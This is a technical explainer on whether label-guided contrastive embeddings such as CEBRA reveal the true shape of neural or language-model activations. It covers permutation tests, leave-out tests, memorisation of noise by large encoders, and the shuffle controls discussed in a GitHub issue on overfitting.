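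In theory, these labels should give three different shapes. If position is the only label, the sampler pairs leftward and rightward runs through the same spot, so both directions should land on one curve with two ends. Direction alone should give two clusters, neither ordered by position. With both labels, each direction should have its own curve.

Schneider and colleagues found that position plus direction was the most informative label and gave the lowest loss. In the preprint, *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (2022), Schneider, Lee and Mathis also tried velocity, alone and paired with position or direction. The clearest structure appeared when they paired position with either direction or velocity, and increasing the number of dimensions from three to eight did not change this. The loss is an imperfect way to compare labels, though, because its lowest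 possible value depends on the label.

The standard label for the rats contained position and direction, and Schneider and colleagues describe the resulting embedding as a continuous loop around the track. A straight track has two ends, so position alone gives no reason to expect a loop. Adding direction splits the track into two lanes, which form a loop if they meet at the ends.

### Hand position and target direction in a monkey

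The second comparison uses electrode recordings from area 2 of a monkey's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and limb position. The monkey's hand moved a handle from a central point towards one of eight targets. In half of the trials the monkey made the movement itself, and in the other half an unexpected bump pushed its arm.

Schneider and colleagues trained some embeddings with the hand's x and y coordinates as a continuous label, and others with the target direction as a discrete label. The embeddings trained on coordinates showed a clear map of hand position. In those trained on direction, the averaged trials formed trajectories, although at the optimum the embedding should shrink to eight points, one for each direction. Training evidently did not complete this collapse, and the remaining spread must come from the activity, since the label does not change during a reach.

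With both labels, active movements had a clear start and stop in the embedding, while passive ones followed a continuous path. The hand-position label could itself produce this difference, because the hand may move differently when something pushes it. The target-direction label can't produce it this way, at least where Schneider and colleagues trained separate embeddings for active and passive trials. The target-direction result is therefore better evidence of a real difference in the neural activity.

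Target direction was harder to decode than hand position or trial type, even from an embedding trained with target direction as the label.

### An open curve with an angle's range

With artificial data, researchers can compare an embedding with the hidden variable that produced the activity. Zhou and Wei (2020), in *Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE*, designed the benchmark that Schneider and colleagues adopted. It works like this:

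1. Draw a label c at random between 0 and 2π.
2. Draw a hidden point from a Gaussian centred on (c, 2 sin c), so that the points scatter around an open wave.
3. Turn the hidden point into firing rates for 100 neurons with a random network.
4. Turn the rates into spike counts by adding Poisson noise.

Schneider and colleagues generated 15,000 samples and trained CEBRA-Behaviour on the spike counts. They entered c as a raw number and used the "delta" rule with a width of 0.1 and Euclidean similarity. They scored each embedding by the R² of a linear regression from it to the true hidden points. Over 100 runs, CEBRA-Behaviour recovered the hidden points significantly better than t-SNE, UMAP and pi-VAE, the label-guided method proposed by Zhou and Wei. CEBRA also beat pi-VAE when the simulated neurons had other kinds of noise.

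A linear regression cannot bend an embedding, so only a curved embedding can match the wave. However, a straight line also scores quite well. If the encoder returned only c, the regression would predict the first hidden coordinate with an R² of 0.89 and the second with 0.55, an average of 0.72. A perfect copy of the wave's centre line would score about 0.90. The score therefore has to be well above 0.72 to be evidence that the embedding follows the wave.

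Entering c as its cosine and sine would be a more revealing test. The sampler would then pair values near 0 with values near 2π, which belong to opposite ends of the wave. The optimal embedding would be close to a ring, even though the hidden variable is an open curve and the spike counts are unchanged.

### Ranking the pairs

The shape can also change when the label stays the same but the loss uses it differently. Zha, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Rank-N-Contrast*, developed a loss for continuous labels such as age or temperature. For a reference i, every other sample j in the batch takes a turn as the positive, and contributes

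−log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where s is the similarity and τ the temperature. The sum runs over the samples k whose labels are at least as far from i's label as j's label is. Samples with closer labels are left out, so the loss never pushes them away on j's account.

Suppose the reference is a photograph of a 20-year-old, and the batch also contains photographs of people aged 30, 0 and 70. When the 30-year-old is the positive, the baby and the 70-year-old are the negatives. When the baby is the positive, only the 70-year-old is a negative, because the 30-year-old is closer in age to the reference. When the 70-year-old is the positive, there are no negatives.

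Zha and colleagues proved that if this loss gets close enough to its lower bound, a sample with a closer label is always more similar to the reference in the embedding than one with a more distant label. This ordering rules out the nearly closed arcs that CEBRA can produce from a label with two ends, because on an arc longer than half a circle, one end lies closer to the other end than to some points in between.

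The Rank-N-Contrast paper compares three training methods using the same outdoor webcam images and air temperature labels. A network trained to predict the temperature directly grouped its features by webcam. Supervised contrastive training also failed to order the features by temperature, but Rank-N-Contrast succeeded. Its rank correlation between label similarity and feature similarity was 0.971, compared with 0.822 for direct prediction.

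Chen, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Neural Embeddings Rank*, applied this loss to brain recordings. Their method, NER, keeps CEBRA's encoder and sampling and changes only the loss. They argue that CEBRA treats a continuous label as many discrete classes, which three dimensions cannot separate well, and that it neglects rare labels. If 5 per cent of a batch are fast movements, only about 5 per cent of CEBRA's references have a fast movement as their positive, whereas NER compares every reference with all the fast movements in the batch.

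CEBRA picks positives by label distance and its optimum keeps the labels in order, so the first argument is too strong. But NER's ranking supplies information about distant labels that narrow pairing mostly lacks.

Chen and colleagues report twenty sessions from three monkeys, recorded in the primary motor cortex (M1), the dorsal premotor cortex (which helps to prepare movements) and the somatosensory cortex. There are fewer than twenty independent recordings, because two brain areas recorded on the same day count as two sessions. The reaching data come from 13 days.

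The table gives test-data R² values for hand velocity in the ten M1 sessions. A negative value means the decoder did worse than always guessing the average.

| Decoder | Tested on | NER | CEBRA | pi-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | same session | 0.71 | −3.08 | −1.21 |
| Linear | other sessions | 0.64 | −3.22 | −2.05 |
| Nearest neighbours | same session | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Nearest neighbours | other sessions | 0.70 | −1.07 | −1.05 |

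A nearest-neighbour decoder finds the most similar training points and averages their velocities. It works for any layout that keeps similar velocities together, whereas a linear decoder works only if velocity changes steadily along straight directions. Within a session, all three methods therefore preserved enough information about velocity, but only NER arranged it so that a linear decoder could use it. The comparison is not perfectly even, because CEBRA had 16 dimensions for the nearest-neighbour decoder and three for the linear one.

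The embeddings also looked different. In M1, NER produced a pinwheel of eight trajectories that left a common starting point, much as the hand leaves the centre. CEBRA's trajectories roughly matched the movements, but their starting points were mostly far apart.

Chen and colleagues found nearly the same pinwheel in both hemispheres, in the premotor cortex and in recordings more than a year apart, and took this as evidence of stable neural dynamics. But the monkey made the same eight movements each time, and the loss arranges points according to the movements, so any area from which the movements can be decoded might produce a similar pinwheel. The somatosensory cortex gave a different shape, which suggests that the activity matters too, although those recordings came from another monkey doing a slightly different task.

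The label's influence on the shape also had limits. In a maze task with 108 combinations of targets and barriers, both NER and CEBRA failed when Chen and colleagues trained them on all the combinations at once.

A different layout does not always improve decoding. In *KinEMbed*, Gilardini and colleagues trained a second encoder on the hand's joint angles so that their geometry would shape the embedding of the muscle signals. Using the same type of decoder for each method, their method reached an R² of 0.732, compared with 0.713 for CEBRA and 0.717 for principal component analysis, which uses no label. The study had 11 participants, too few to establish that these differences are real.

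### Choosing the shape in advance

When the labels are classes, researchers can choose the shape. Gill, Vakilian and Thrampoulidis (2023) did this in *Engineering the Neural Collapse Geometry of Supervised-Contrastive Loss* with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They chose a fixed point for each class, called a prototype, and added copies of all ten to every training batch. The loss treats a prototype as another member of its class. Since the prototypes are fixed, training moves each image's embedding towards the prototype of its own class and away from the others.

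Gill and colleagues first made five of the classes 10 or 100 times rarer than the others, which normally distorts the simplex that contrastive training produces. When they added prototypes to the batch at the corners of a regular simplex, the class averages moved back towards that shape. They matched it nearly perfectly once prototypes made up about 20 per cent of the batch.

They then tried three sets of prototypes, using a simplified loss for the case where prototypes far outnumber images. The first set was a regular simplex, the second had wider angles between the rare classes, and the third put all five common classes at the same point. The embeddings followed the prototypes each time. In the third case, images from five different classes ended up together because the researchers had given those classes the same prototype, so their closeness is not evidence that the images look alike.

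Later work shows more exactly how a researcher can control the distance between classes. *Global Pre-fixing, Local Adjusting* (2025), a paper on networks that learn several tasks in sequence, proves that if the cosine between different classes may not fall below a chosen value k, the optimum is still a regular simplex, but its radius is √((1 − 1/K)(1 − k)) for K classes. With ten classes and k = 0.5, the radius shrinks from 1 to about 0.67.

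*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) proves that the supervised contrastive loss and a prototype-based loss have the same optimal arrangements when classes are balanced and embeddings have length one.

### Does the label "strongly shape" the embedding?

Schneider and colleagues made a similar observation about pi-VAE, which they modified to read ten time bins at once. They compared the modified method's rat embeddings with and without labels. The embeddings differed, and the preprint describes those made without the label prior as more entangled. Schneider and colleagues concluded that the label prior "strongly shapes the output embedding structure" of the modified method.

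The method belongs to a family called variational autoencoders. One network estimates a low-dimensional hidden point z from the activations x, and a second network predicts the activations from z. Training rewards accurate predictions and keeps the estimates of z close to a prior, a distribution that describes where z is likely to be before anyone looks at the activations. In pi-VAE, this prior depends on the label u. Each value of a discrete label has its own Gaussian, while for a continuous label a small network computes the Gaussian's centre and width. The model learns these Gaussians during training, then combines both sources of information:

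q(z | x, u) ∝ q(z | x) · p(z | u)

The first factor is the estimate from the activations and the second is the label prior. If, along one dimension, the activations give an estimate of 2 with variance 1, and the label prior is centred at 0 with variance 0.25, the product is centred at 0.4. The label has therefore moved the point four fifths of the way towards the prior's centre.

Zhou and Wei checked how much this last step matters by leaving out the prior after training and plotting the estimate from the activations alone. In both rat and monkey data, the structure was similar but more diffuse. This seems to conflict with what Schneider and colleagues found, though the two teams used different versions of the method. The label also still influenced training in Zhou and Wei's check. When they trained an otherwise similar autoencoder with no label prior, its plots were tangled for both datasets.

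In their monkey recordings, the label was one of eight reach directions, entered as separate classes with no order. The first two dimensions still laid out the eight directions much like the real targets. That order must have come from the recorded neurons, 192 cells in the premotor cortex, rather than from the label.

With position and running direction as labels, pi-VAE turned the rat's recordings into two roughly parallel bands, one for each direction. CEBRA made a loop from the same rat's recordings with the same two variables. Whether the picture is a loop therefore depends on the method as well as on the recordings and the label.

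The remark about pi-VAE applies only partly to CEBRA-Behaviour. CEBRA's encoder never takes the label as input, so the label cannot move a point after the encoder has placed it. The label still affects the embedding through the choice of training pairs, and Schneider and colleagues write that CEBRA uses behaviour and other auxiliary information "to shape the geometry of the embedding space".

Schneider and colleagues see this as the purpose of the label-guided mode, in which each label is a hypothesis to test. According to CEBRA's user guide, the embedding collapses if the activity does not encode the label. The guide calls this "a feature, not a bug" and presents it as a way to rule out labels.

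A label-guided embedding is a reasonable way to test whether neural activity contains a variable, but the embedding's shape does not establish the shape of the activity. A rat's hippocampus can contain information about both position and running direction, and an embedding guided by position alone should differ in shape from one guided by both. The activity is the same in both cases, so we cannot infer its shape from either embedding alone.

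## Does a ring in the embedding show a ring in the activations?

A ring in the embedding does not by itself show a ring in the activations. If fresh data also form a ring in the embedding, the label is decodable, meaning that activations from outside the training set still predict it. But a label can be perfectly decodable from activations that are not arranged in its shape. That arrangement would require, for example, that the activations for 10 degrees lie closer to those for 20 degrees than to those for 180.

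### What the encoder keeps

In the supplement to the CEBRA paper, Schneider and colleagues write the activations at one moment as

s = g(c, k, z)

Here c stands for the continuous labels, k for the discrete labels, and z for everything else that affects the neurons. As in Proposition 7, g is injective, so some function g̃ can recover both kinds of label from the activations. Label-guided training then produces "an embedding space representing c and k, but not z".

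The optimal encoder equals this g̃ up to an affine map, regardless of the distances between the activations. A ring on fresh data is evidence that the trained encoder approximates g̃, and therefore that the label can be decoded from the activations.

Discarding z can also hide part of the shape. Suppose c is an animal's heading and z is a second angle, such as the phase of a slow rhythm, that the same neurons also encode. The activations could then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Betti numbers of a torus, which count connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities, are 1, 2 and 1. Positive pairs match in heading regardless of phase, so the embedding would still be a ring, with Betti numbers 1, 1 and 0. The activations would contain a loop for heading, but their overall shape would not be a ring.

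### A code with no ring

In a simple counterexample, the activations have no circular arrangement. Twelve neurons each cover a different 30-degree bin of heading. Each fires at a rate of 1 when the animal faces its bin and is silent otherwise, so the activation vector for bin i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Any two of these vectors are at right angles and √2 apart. Neighbouring bins are therefore as far apart as opposite ones, and the activations contain no information about which bins are neighbours.

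A linear encoder can still turn the twelve bin vectors into a perfect ring. The encoder can be a matrix with two rows and twelve columns, where column i is (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ). Multiplying this matrix by the vector for bin i gives column i, the point at angle θᵢ on the circle. The ring also remains visible in fresh data. If each neuron has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the embedded points scatter by about 0.12 in each direction, while neighbouring bins on the ring are 0.52 apart.

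The order of the bins on this ring comes entirely from the label. If a researcher renames the bins by a fixed rule, so that activations recorded at 30 degrees always carry the label 150 degrees, for example, the label is as decodable as before, and rearranging the matrix's columns gives an equally perfect ring in the new order. Ignoring rotations and reflections, twelve bins can be arranged around a circle in 11!/2 = 19,958,400 orders, and this encoder can produce any of them equally easily.

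Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, describe the same problem for maps. They trained linear probes, which are linear regressions, to predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on its name. Suppose the model has a nearly orthogonal feature for each country. A probe could then weight each feature by its country's coordinates and put every city at the centre of its country. The model would represent only which country a city is in, and the probe would have learned the map from the coordinates in its training data.

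### Why a linear encoder is not enough

Restricting the encoder to linear maps does not solve the problem, because the encoder in the counterexample was already linear. A linear map plus a constant can send K points to any K targets, in any shape and order, if the points are affinely independent. Three points are affinely independent if they are not on one line, and four are if they are not in one plane. In general, K points are affinely independent if the K − 1 differences between the first point and the others are linearly independent. A linear map can send those differences to any K − 1 vectors, and adding the right constant then puts every point on its target.

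In a space with D dimensions, up to D + 1 points in general position are affinely independent, so a linear encoder can map them to any positions. With 120 recorded neurons, it could arrange 121 average activity patterns to match the label. On the rats' 1.6-metre track, that is one pattern for every 1.3 centimetres.

The effect is visible in language models. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared candidate shapes for the same activations. Their method works like this:

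1. Choose a shape, such as a line or a circle, and work out the distances between labels that it implies.
2. Find points with those distances.
3. Fit a linear map from the activations to those points.
4. Measure on held-out examples how far the mapped distances differ from the intended ones.

Each score is the negative logarithm of the error, so higher is better. For the four seasons in Llama-3.1-8B, a line scored 6.13, a circle 5.98 and four equally distant clusters 6.42. All three fits were nearly perfect, as the rule predicts when there are only four labels. For warm and cold months, the line and the clusters had identical scores, because with two points they are the same shape.

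Calendar dates separated the shapes better, with 2.21 for a circle, 1.73 for a line and 0.46 for clusters. There were 365 possible dates and at most 500 examples, so some test dates did not appear in training and the map could not memorise a position for every date. Clusters were also at a disadvantage, because hundreds of equally distant clusters do not fit into the three dimensions that Tiblias and colleagues used.

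### Three codes compared

Real neurons often respond to a range of headings, so neighbouring headings produce similar activations. Suppose each of the twelve neurons fires at 1 for its own bin and at 0.4 for the bins on either side. The activations now form a loop, but the loop isn't round, because all bins more than two steps apart are equally distant. The table compares this code with the separate neurons above and with a flat ring, in which the activations form a circle of radius 1 in a single plane.

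| | Flat ring | Overlapping neurons | Separate neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between neighbouring bins | 0.52 | 1.02 | 1.41 |
| Distance between bins two steps apart | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.41 |
| Distance between opposite bins | 2.00 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| Variance in the plane of the ring | 100% | 45% | 18% |
| Scatter in the embedding, true order | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Scatter in the embedding, permuted order | no linear encoder works | 0.40 | 0.12 |
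| Position of a left-out bin (0 = centre, 1 = correct place) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0 |

The encoder in the last three rows is linear and has the smallest weights that put every training bin exactly on the ring. The scatter is calculated for noise of 0.05 per neuron. The permuted order goes round the circle in steps of five bins: 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7, 12, 5, 10, 3, 8.

With the labels in their true order, all three codes produce a perfect ring of twelve average positions. They differ in the other measurements, which the tests below use.

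### Permuting the order of the labels

One test is to divide the label into bins, reorder the bins by a fixed permutation, retrain the encoder, and compare its loss on held-out data with the loss for the true order. It is better to repeat this with several permutations. A fixed permutation leaves the label decodable and changes only which values count as neighbours, whereas random shuffling breaks the match between each moment and its label, so it tests only whether the label is decodable.

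The comparison is fair because both orders have the same lowest possible loss. Schneider and colleagues show that this minimum is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of positives and negatives in the limit of many negatives. This divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and renaming equally common bins does not change it. Any difference in the loss therefore comes from how easily the encoder can produce each order from the activations.

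With separate neurons, both orders give a scatter of 0.12, so the test does not distinguish them and supports only the claim that the label is decodable. With overlapping neurons, permuting the order raises the scatter from 0.07 to 0.40, almost the distance between neighbouring points on the ring, so the held-out loss should be clearly worse for the permuted order. With a flat ring, a linear encoder cannot produce the permuted order, but a large enough nonlinear one can, so it makes sense to also compare the smallest encoder that works for each order.

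If the true label order beats most permutations, activations with neighbouring labels resemble each other more than activations with distant labels do, but this doesn't show that the activations form a closed loop. An open curve has eleven of the ring's twelve links between neighbours, so the true order would beat most permutations on an open curve too. To check for closure, a researcher has to look at the twelfth link, between the two ends.

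Two features of CEBRA could spoil the test. First, its encoder for the rat data reads ten consecutive time bins. Windows a tenth of a second apart share six bins, and a turning animal passes through several neighbouring headings within a single window. Neighbouring headings would therefore give similar inputs even if each had separate neurons, and the true order would do better than the permuted one because of how the animal moves. An encoder that reads one bin at a time avoids this. Second, the "time_delta" sampling rule takes its step sizes from changes in the label over time. After a permutation, a small turn can change the label by a large amount, so the positives spread out. Using the "delta" rule with the same width for both orders keeps the comparison fair.

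This version of the test, for contrastive encoders, follows from the argument but is not established practice. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a similar test. They fitted a generalised helix, a combination of a line and several circles, to the activations of the language model GPT-J for the numbers 0 to 99. To check whether the model used this structure, they replaced its activations for a number with the helix's predictions and measured how far the model's preference for the correct sum recovered. The helix often worked better than a principal component fit with the same number of dimensions. When they randomised the order of the numbers and refitted the helix, it had no causal effect.

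Their fit also runs in the opposite direction from CEBRA's encoder, predicting the activations from the label. It uses nine functions of the number: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods. Nine functions cannot reproduce a hundred unrelated activation vectors, so the fit can succeed only if the activations vary with the number in roughly that way. In the code with separate neurons, a similar fit using the cosine and sine of the heading would explain only 18 per cent of the variance, even though the heading can be decoded perfectly.

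The control that Tiblias and colleagues used confirms that the activations carry information about the label, which is also true of the separate neurons, but it does not test order. They shuffled the labels and the scores collapsed, which they took as evidence that their method doesn't force a shape onto the activations. Shuffling also reduced the score for the seasons as clusters by 4.5 in Llama-3.2-3B, even though equally distant clusters have no order to destroy.

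### Leaving out an arc

Another test is to train without any activations from one stretch of the label, such as headings between 60 and 90 degrees, and then embed the held-out activations. If they fall into the gap in the ring, the encoder cannot have memorised their positions, so it has found a relation between neighbouring headings that extends to headings absent from training. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) similarly argues that if a decoder can reconstruct what an animal or person saw for stimuli far beyond its training set, its structure probably captures something about the neural code.

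In the example with overlapping neurons, a single left-out bin lands in the right direction from the centre, 92 per cent of the way to its correct place. With separate neurons, it lands exactly at the centre, because training never gave its neuron any weight. If the neurons overlap but the labels are in the permuted order, the bin lands beyond the ring on the opposite side.

A failure with a wide gap is weak evidence against a loop, so it is worth trying several widths. When three neighbouring bins are missing from the training data for the overlapping neurons, the middle bin lands only 18 per cent of the way out, although the activations do form a loop. With cosine similarity, it also helps to check the encoder's output before it is scaled to length one, because the scaling moves even a point near the centre out to the surface of the sphere, where it may fall into the gap by chance.

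Gurnee and Tegmark's block holdout is the closest published test. They left out one whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time, then predicted the coordinates or dates of the missing items. They measured the error for an item as the share of all items whose predictions lay closer to its true position than its own prediction did. A score of 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. The results for their largest model, Llama-2-70b, were as follows:

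| Dataset | Block included in training | Block left out |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Predictions barely worsened for dates but worsened more for places, and those for New York City were close to chance. The probe tended to put left-out countries and states in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned features of space and that the probe has memorised how to convert them to human coordinates. They add that a hierarchy of simple features could produce the same result. For example, if a model has a feature for Europe, a probe trained without France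 could still place it near Germany.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tried a milder version. They left out all numbers ending in 3, fitted a helix with a period of 100 to the rest, and projected the missing numbers onto it. These landed roughly where expected, with 93 between 89 and 95. Every missing number had close neighbours on both sides in the training data, so this was an easier test than leaving out a whole arc, such as all the numbers from 40 to 59.

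### Measuring the original activations

The most direct approach is to skip the encoder and measure the activations. A researcher can average the activations for each label value and check whether the distances between these averages grow with the distance between labels. As the first three rows of the table show, the distances keep growing in a flat ring, grow only for nearby bins if the neurons overlap, and stay constant if the neurons are separate.

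A second measure is the share of the variance between bins that lies in the plane of the ring. With separate neurons, this share is 2/11, or 18 per cent, for the true order and for any permuted order. With overlapping neurons, it is 45 per cent for the true order and 1.5 per cent for the permuted order in the table.

A third option is to look for loops by connecting all pairs of points closer than some threshold, filling in every triangle of connected points, and gradually raising the threshold. In the flat ring, a loop appears at 0.52 and remains until 1.73. With overlapping neurons, it lasts from 1.02 to 1.62. With separate neurons, no loop appears, because all twelve points connect to each other at the same threshold.

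Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, applied distance tests of this kind to language models. They connected each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest routes through the network. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the lengths of these routes had a correlation of 0.97 with distances around the calendar, which is good evidence of a loop in date order.

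Results were more mixed for years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. The years were almost perfectly ordered along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation between distances rose to 0.99. A test of order could not have detected this stretching, because the order is the same on both scales.

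In their tests, a single false shortcut in the network can cause large errors, and they often had to remove such connections by hand. They also had to reduce the text embeddings to a few principal components before the distances matched the calendar. The components they removed often had clear structure too, so the calendar describes only part of how the model arranges dates. The more recent *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits curves directly in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and finds cyclic structure for weekdays and months.

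An analysis of the activations can also miss a ring that is there. Running speed, arousal or slow drift may account for most of the distance between the activations at two moments and hide a small ring. Averaging within each bin removes much of this variation if it is unrelated to the label. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the first several principal components separated types of entity, such as songs and books, rather than places or times. A plot of the first two components could therefore have missed an arrangement by place or time.

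Decodability can also imply a loop on theoretical grounds. Modell and colleagues point out that if each value of a circular quantity has its own activations, and these change continuously with the value, then the activations must form a closed loop, though it may be stretched or bent. A neuroscientist who measures gradual, overlapping responses to heading therefore has good grounds to expect a loop. The ring in the embedding is not evidence of continuity, since separate neurons also produce one.

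### Does a smooth encoder solve the problem?

One could still argue that a ring in the embedding is evidence of a ring in the activations, because real encoders learn some arrangements more easily than others. If a small, smooth encoder produces a ring, the activations may already have had roughly that shape.

*Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* (Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues, 2025), by CEBRA's developers, makes this idea precise by adding a smoothness penalty to the contrastive loss. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each embedding coordinate responds to each neuron. The developers first train without the penalty to find the lowest contrastive loss, then increase the penalty's weight as far as they can without raising that loss. They wanted to find out which neurons contribute to which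 part of the embedding, but the penalty could also be used to compare label orders.

For a linear encoder, the Jacobian is the weight matrix. With overlapping neurons, the smallest penalty for a perfect ring is 4.2 in the true order and 127 in the permuted order. The defence is therefore partly right, because smoothness strongly favours the true order when neighbouring headings have similar activations. With separate neurons, the penalty is 12 for both orders, and the picture is still a perfect ring. The value 12 would change if the neurons fired at different rates, so we can tell whether smoothness favours one order only by comparing the penalties for both.

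The penalty also doesn't stop the label from determining the embedding's shape. Its weight increases only as far as the contrastive loss allows, so training selects the smoothest encoder among those that already fit the label. If the label were permuted and the encoder could still fit it, training would select the smoothest encoder for the permuted ring.

Smoothness can still help to recover a true structure if that structure is smooth. Wang, Tsin and Engel (2023), in *Predictive variational autoencoder for learning robust representations of time-series data*, trained 288 variational autoencoders on artificial data with three clusters. None separated the clusters well, and a lower validation loss had little relation to better separation. They then trained networks to predict the next moment instead, and selected those whose hidden points moved least from one moment to the next. This recovered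 the hidden structure of their artificial data much better, including a spiral that they had designed so that points moved smoothly and steadily along it over time. With a brain recording, nobody knows in advance whether the activations are as smooth as such a method assumes.

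## Can the label's shape appear when the activations carry no information about it?

Yes, a large encoder trained for a long time on few samples can arrange pure noise in the label's shape, because it memorises where each training sample belongs. Held-out data reveal the problem because their embeddings are not ordered by label, as long as the data are really separate from the training set.

### How an encoder memorises a label

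With unlimited data, the network could not memorise. If the activations carry no information about the label, the ratio of positive to negative probability in Proposition 1 is 1 for every pair. Its logarithm is 0, so the best similarity is the same for all pairs and all points coincide. The loss is then log n for n negatives, or about 6.24 for a batch of 512. Points spread evenly over a sphere give a loss about 0.16 higher at a temperature of 1. Schneider and colleagues note that training rarely brings all the points together, because the network's random initial weights scatter them.

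When the activations carry no information about the label, no arrangement of the embeddings can legitimately bring the loss below log n. If the training loss is clearly lower, the encoder has usually fit chance patterns in the sample. The exception is a sampler that often pairs a bin with itself, which lowers the loss without any learning.

A linear encoder shows how large these accidents can be. As the counterexample with separate neurons showed, it can send D + 1 points in D dimensions wherever the label requires. With more samples it can still fit part of the label. Suppose the inputs are random numbers and a linear regression predicts the cosine and sine of an unrelated heading. With N samples and D inputs, the expected R² is D/(N − 1) on the training data and about −D/(N − D − 1) on new data. An encoder that reads ten bins from 120 neurons has 1,200 inputs, which gives these values:

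| Training samples | R² on training data | R² on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.80 | −4.0 |
| 2,400 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| 12,000 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 120,000 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

With 1,500 samples, the training points form a fuzzy ring with the headings in order. With 2,400, the hole in the middle has mostly filled in, and with 120,000 the ring is gone.

A neural network can memorise more than a linear map can, and how much depends on its size. CEBRA's ten-bin encoder, reading 120 neurons and producing three outputs, has about 17,000 weights with the default 32 hidden units and about 655,000 with 256. A ten-minute recording in 25-millisecond bins contains 24,000 bins. Placing each bin on a sphere takes two numbers, so placing them all takes 48,000. By this rough count, only the larger encoder is big enough to memorise the recording point by point.

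Held-out points from such an encoder can look misleadingly orderly. If all the training targets lie on a flat ring in three dimensions, a linear encoder never uses the third dimension, so scaling its outputs to length one puts fresh noise on the same circle as the training data. The headings are now scrambled around the circle, but this is visible only when the plot is coloured by label.

UMAP draws its map from connections between neighbouring samples, and its supervised mode produces shapes from noise more directly. Before drawing the map, this mode weakens every connection between samples with different labels, by more than 99 per cent on the default setting. With random input and two equally common classes, about half of the connections link different classes and almost vanish, so the map separates the classes. New samples have no labels to weaken their connections, so they land in either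 cluster at random.

### CEBRA's shuffle control

Schneider and colleagues tested for this problem by shuffling the rats' labels and retraining. With the true position and direction as the label, they decoded the rat's position with an R² of 73.35 per cent and a median error of 5.8 centimetres. With shuffled labels, the R² was −49.90 per cent and the median error was 44.7 centimetres.

The shuffled scores are about what guessing would give. If a rat is equally likely to be anywhere on a 1.6-metre track, always guessing the middle gives an R² of 0 per cent and a median error of 40 centimetres. Guessing a random position gives an R² of −100 per cent and a median error of about 47 centimetres. A nearest-neighbour decoder that averages a few unrelated positions should fall in between.

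The 5.8-centimetre error cannot be the result of memorised positions, because it was measured on data held out from training. The researchers divided each recording into round trips along the track and assigned whole trips to training, validation or test sets, in three different splits. They used the validation set to choose how many neighbours the decoder averaged, and the test set to measure the reported error.

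Because the shuffled score is measured on test trips, it cannot rule out a ring in the training data. An encoder that had memorised the shuffled labels could form a perfect ring there and still score −49.90 per cent on the test trips. Other results make such memorisation unlikely at the paper's settings. The plots with shuffled labels had no visible structure, and the loss was considerably higher than with true labels. Schneider and colleagues also trained 500 embeddings with shuffled labels on a full recording, and their Betti numbers suggested a covered sphere rather than a ring.

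A second control used recordings from the visual cortex of mice that watched the same video ten times. The labels were features that an image network had computed from each frame. Schneider and colleagues identified more than 95 per cent of the frames in the last showing to within one second when they used the true features, but decoding was poor when they shuffled the features.

Shuffling the labels creates a complication because it turns the "time_delta" steps into differences between random moments. On the rats' track, two random positions are 53 centimetres apart on average, so the sampler draws positives from all over the track. These pairs hardly describe a line or a loop that an encoder could memorise. They should produce an unstructured embedding even if the encoder is large enough to memorise a tighter set of pairs.

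Schneider and colleagues also make the general claim that if no mapping exists between label and signal, CEBRA "will not learn a structured embedding". CEBRA's user guide similarly states that the embedding collapses when the data do not encode the label. But the supplement to Schneider and colleagues' paper derives the lowest loss for unlimited samples, and Proposition 7 assumes that the label helps to generate the activity. Neither result covers a large encoder trained on a short recording.

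### Issue 226

Jake Graving tested this case on CEBRA's example data from rats and a monkey by shuffling the neural data and leaving the labels intact. *How to test for: overfitting in CEBRA Supervised Embeddings*, Graving's issue 226 in CEBRA's GitHub repository, reports that the embeddings stayed highly consistent with those from the original data, decoding accuracy stayed high, and the loss stayed low. Graving concluded that such scores were "the null expectation for any sufficiently flexible encoder network" and asked for a correction of the CEBRA paper, or a retraction if the problem could not be fixed. The code is in the repository *cebra_shuffle_overfit*, which Graving created on 24 February 2025.

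Graving later added corrections to the report:

- The problem is not widespread. It occurs only with small datasets, large models and long training.
- Users can detect and manage it with a split into training and validation data and by watching the loss curves.
- The package already had functions for validation, and the published results came from held-out test sets.
- The original call for a correction or retraction had overestimated the scope of the issue.

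Graving also noted that the demos now make validation more prominent and that the documentation includes advice on best practices. An older list of CEBRA's *Demo Notebooks* begins with the hippocampus demo, while the newer list begins with a best-practices notebook. iTuna, a package that measures how well repeated runs agree, has its own version of that notebook. This version trains on the first 80 per cent of a rat recording and also checks the agreement on the last 20 per cent.

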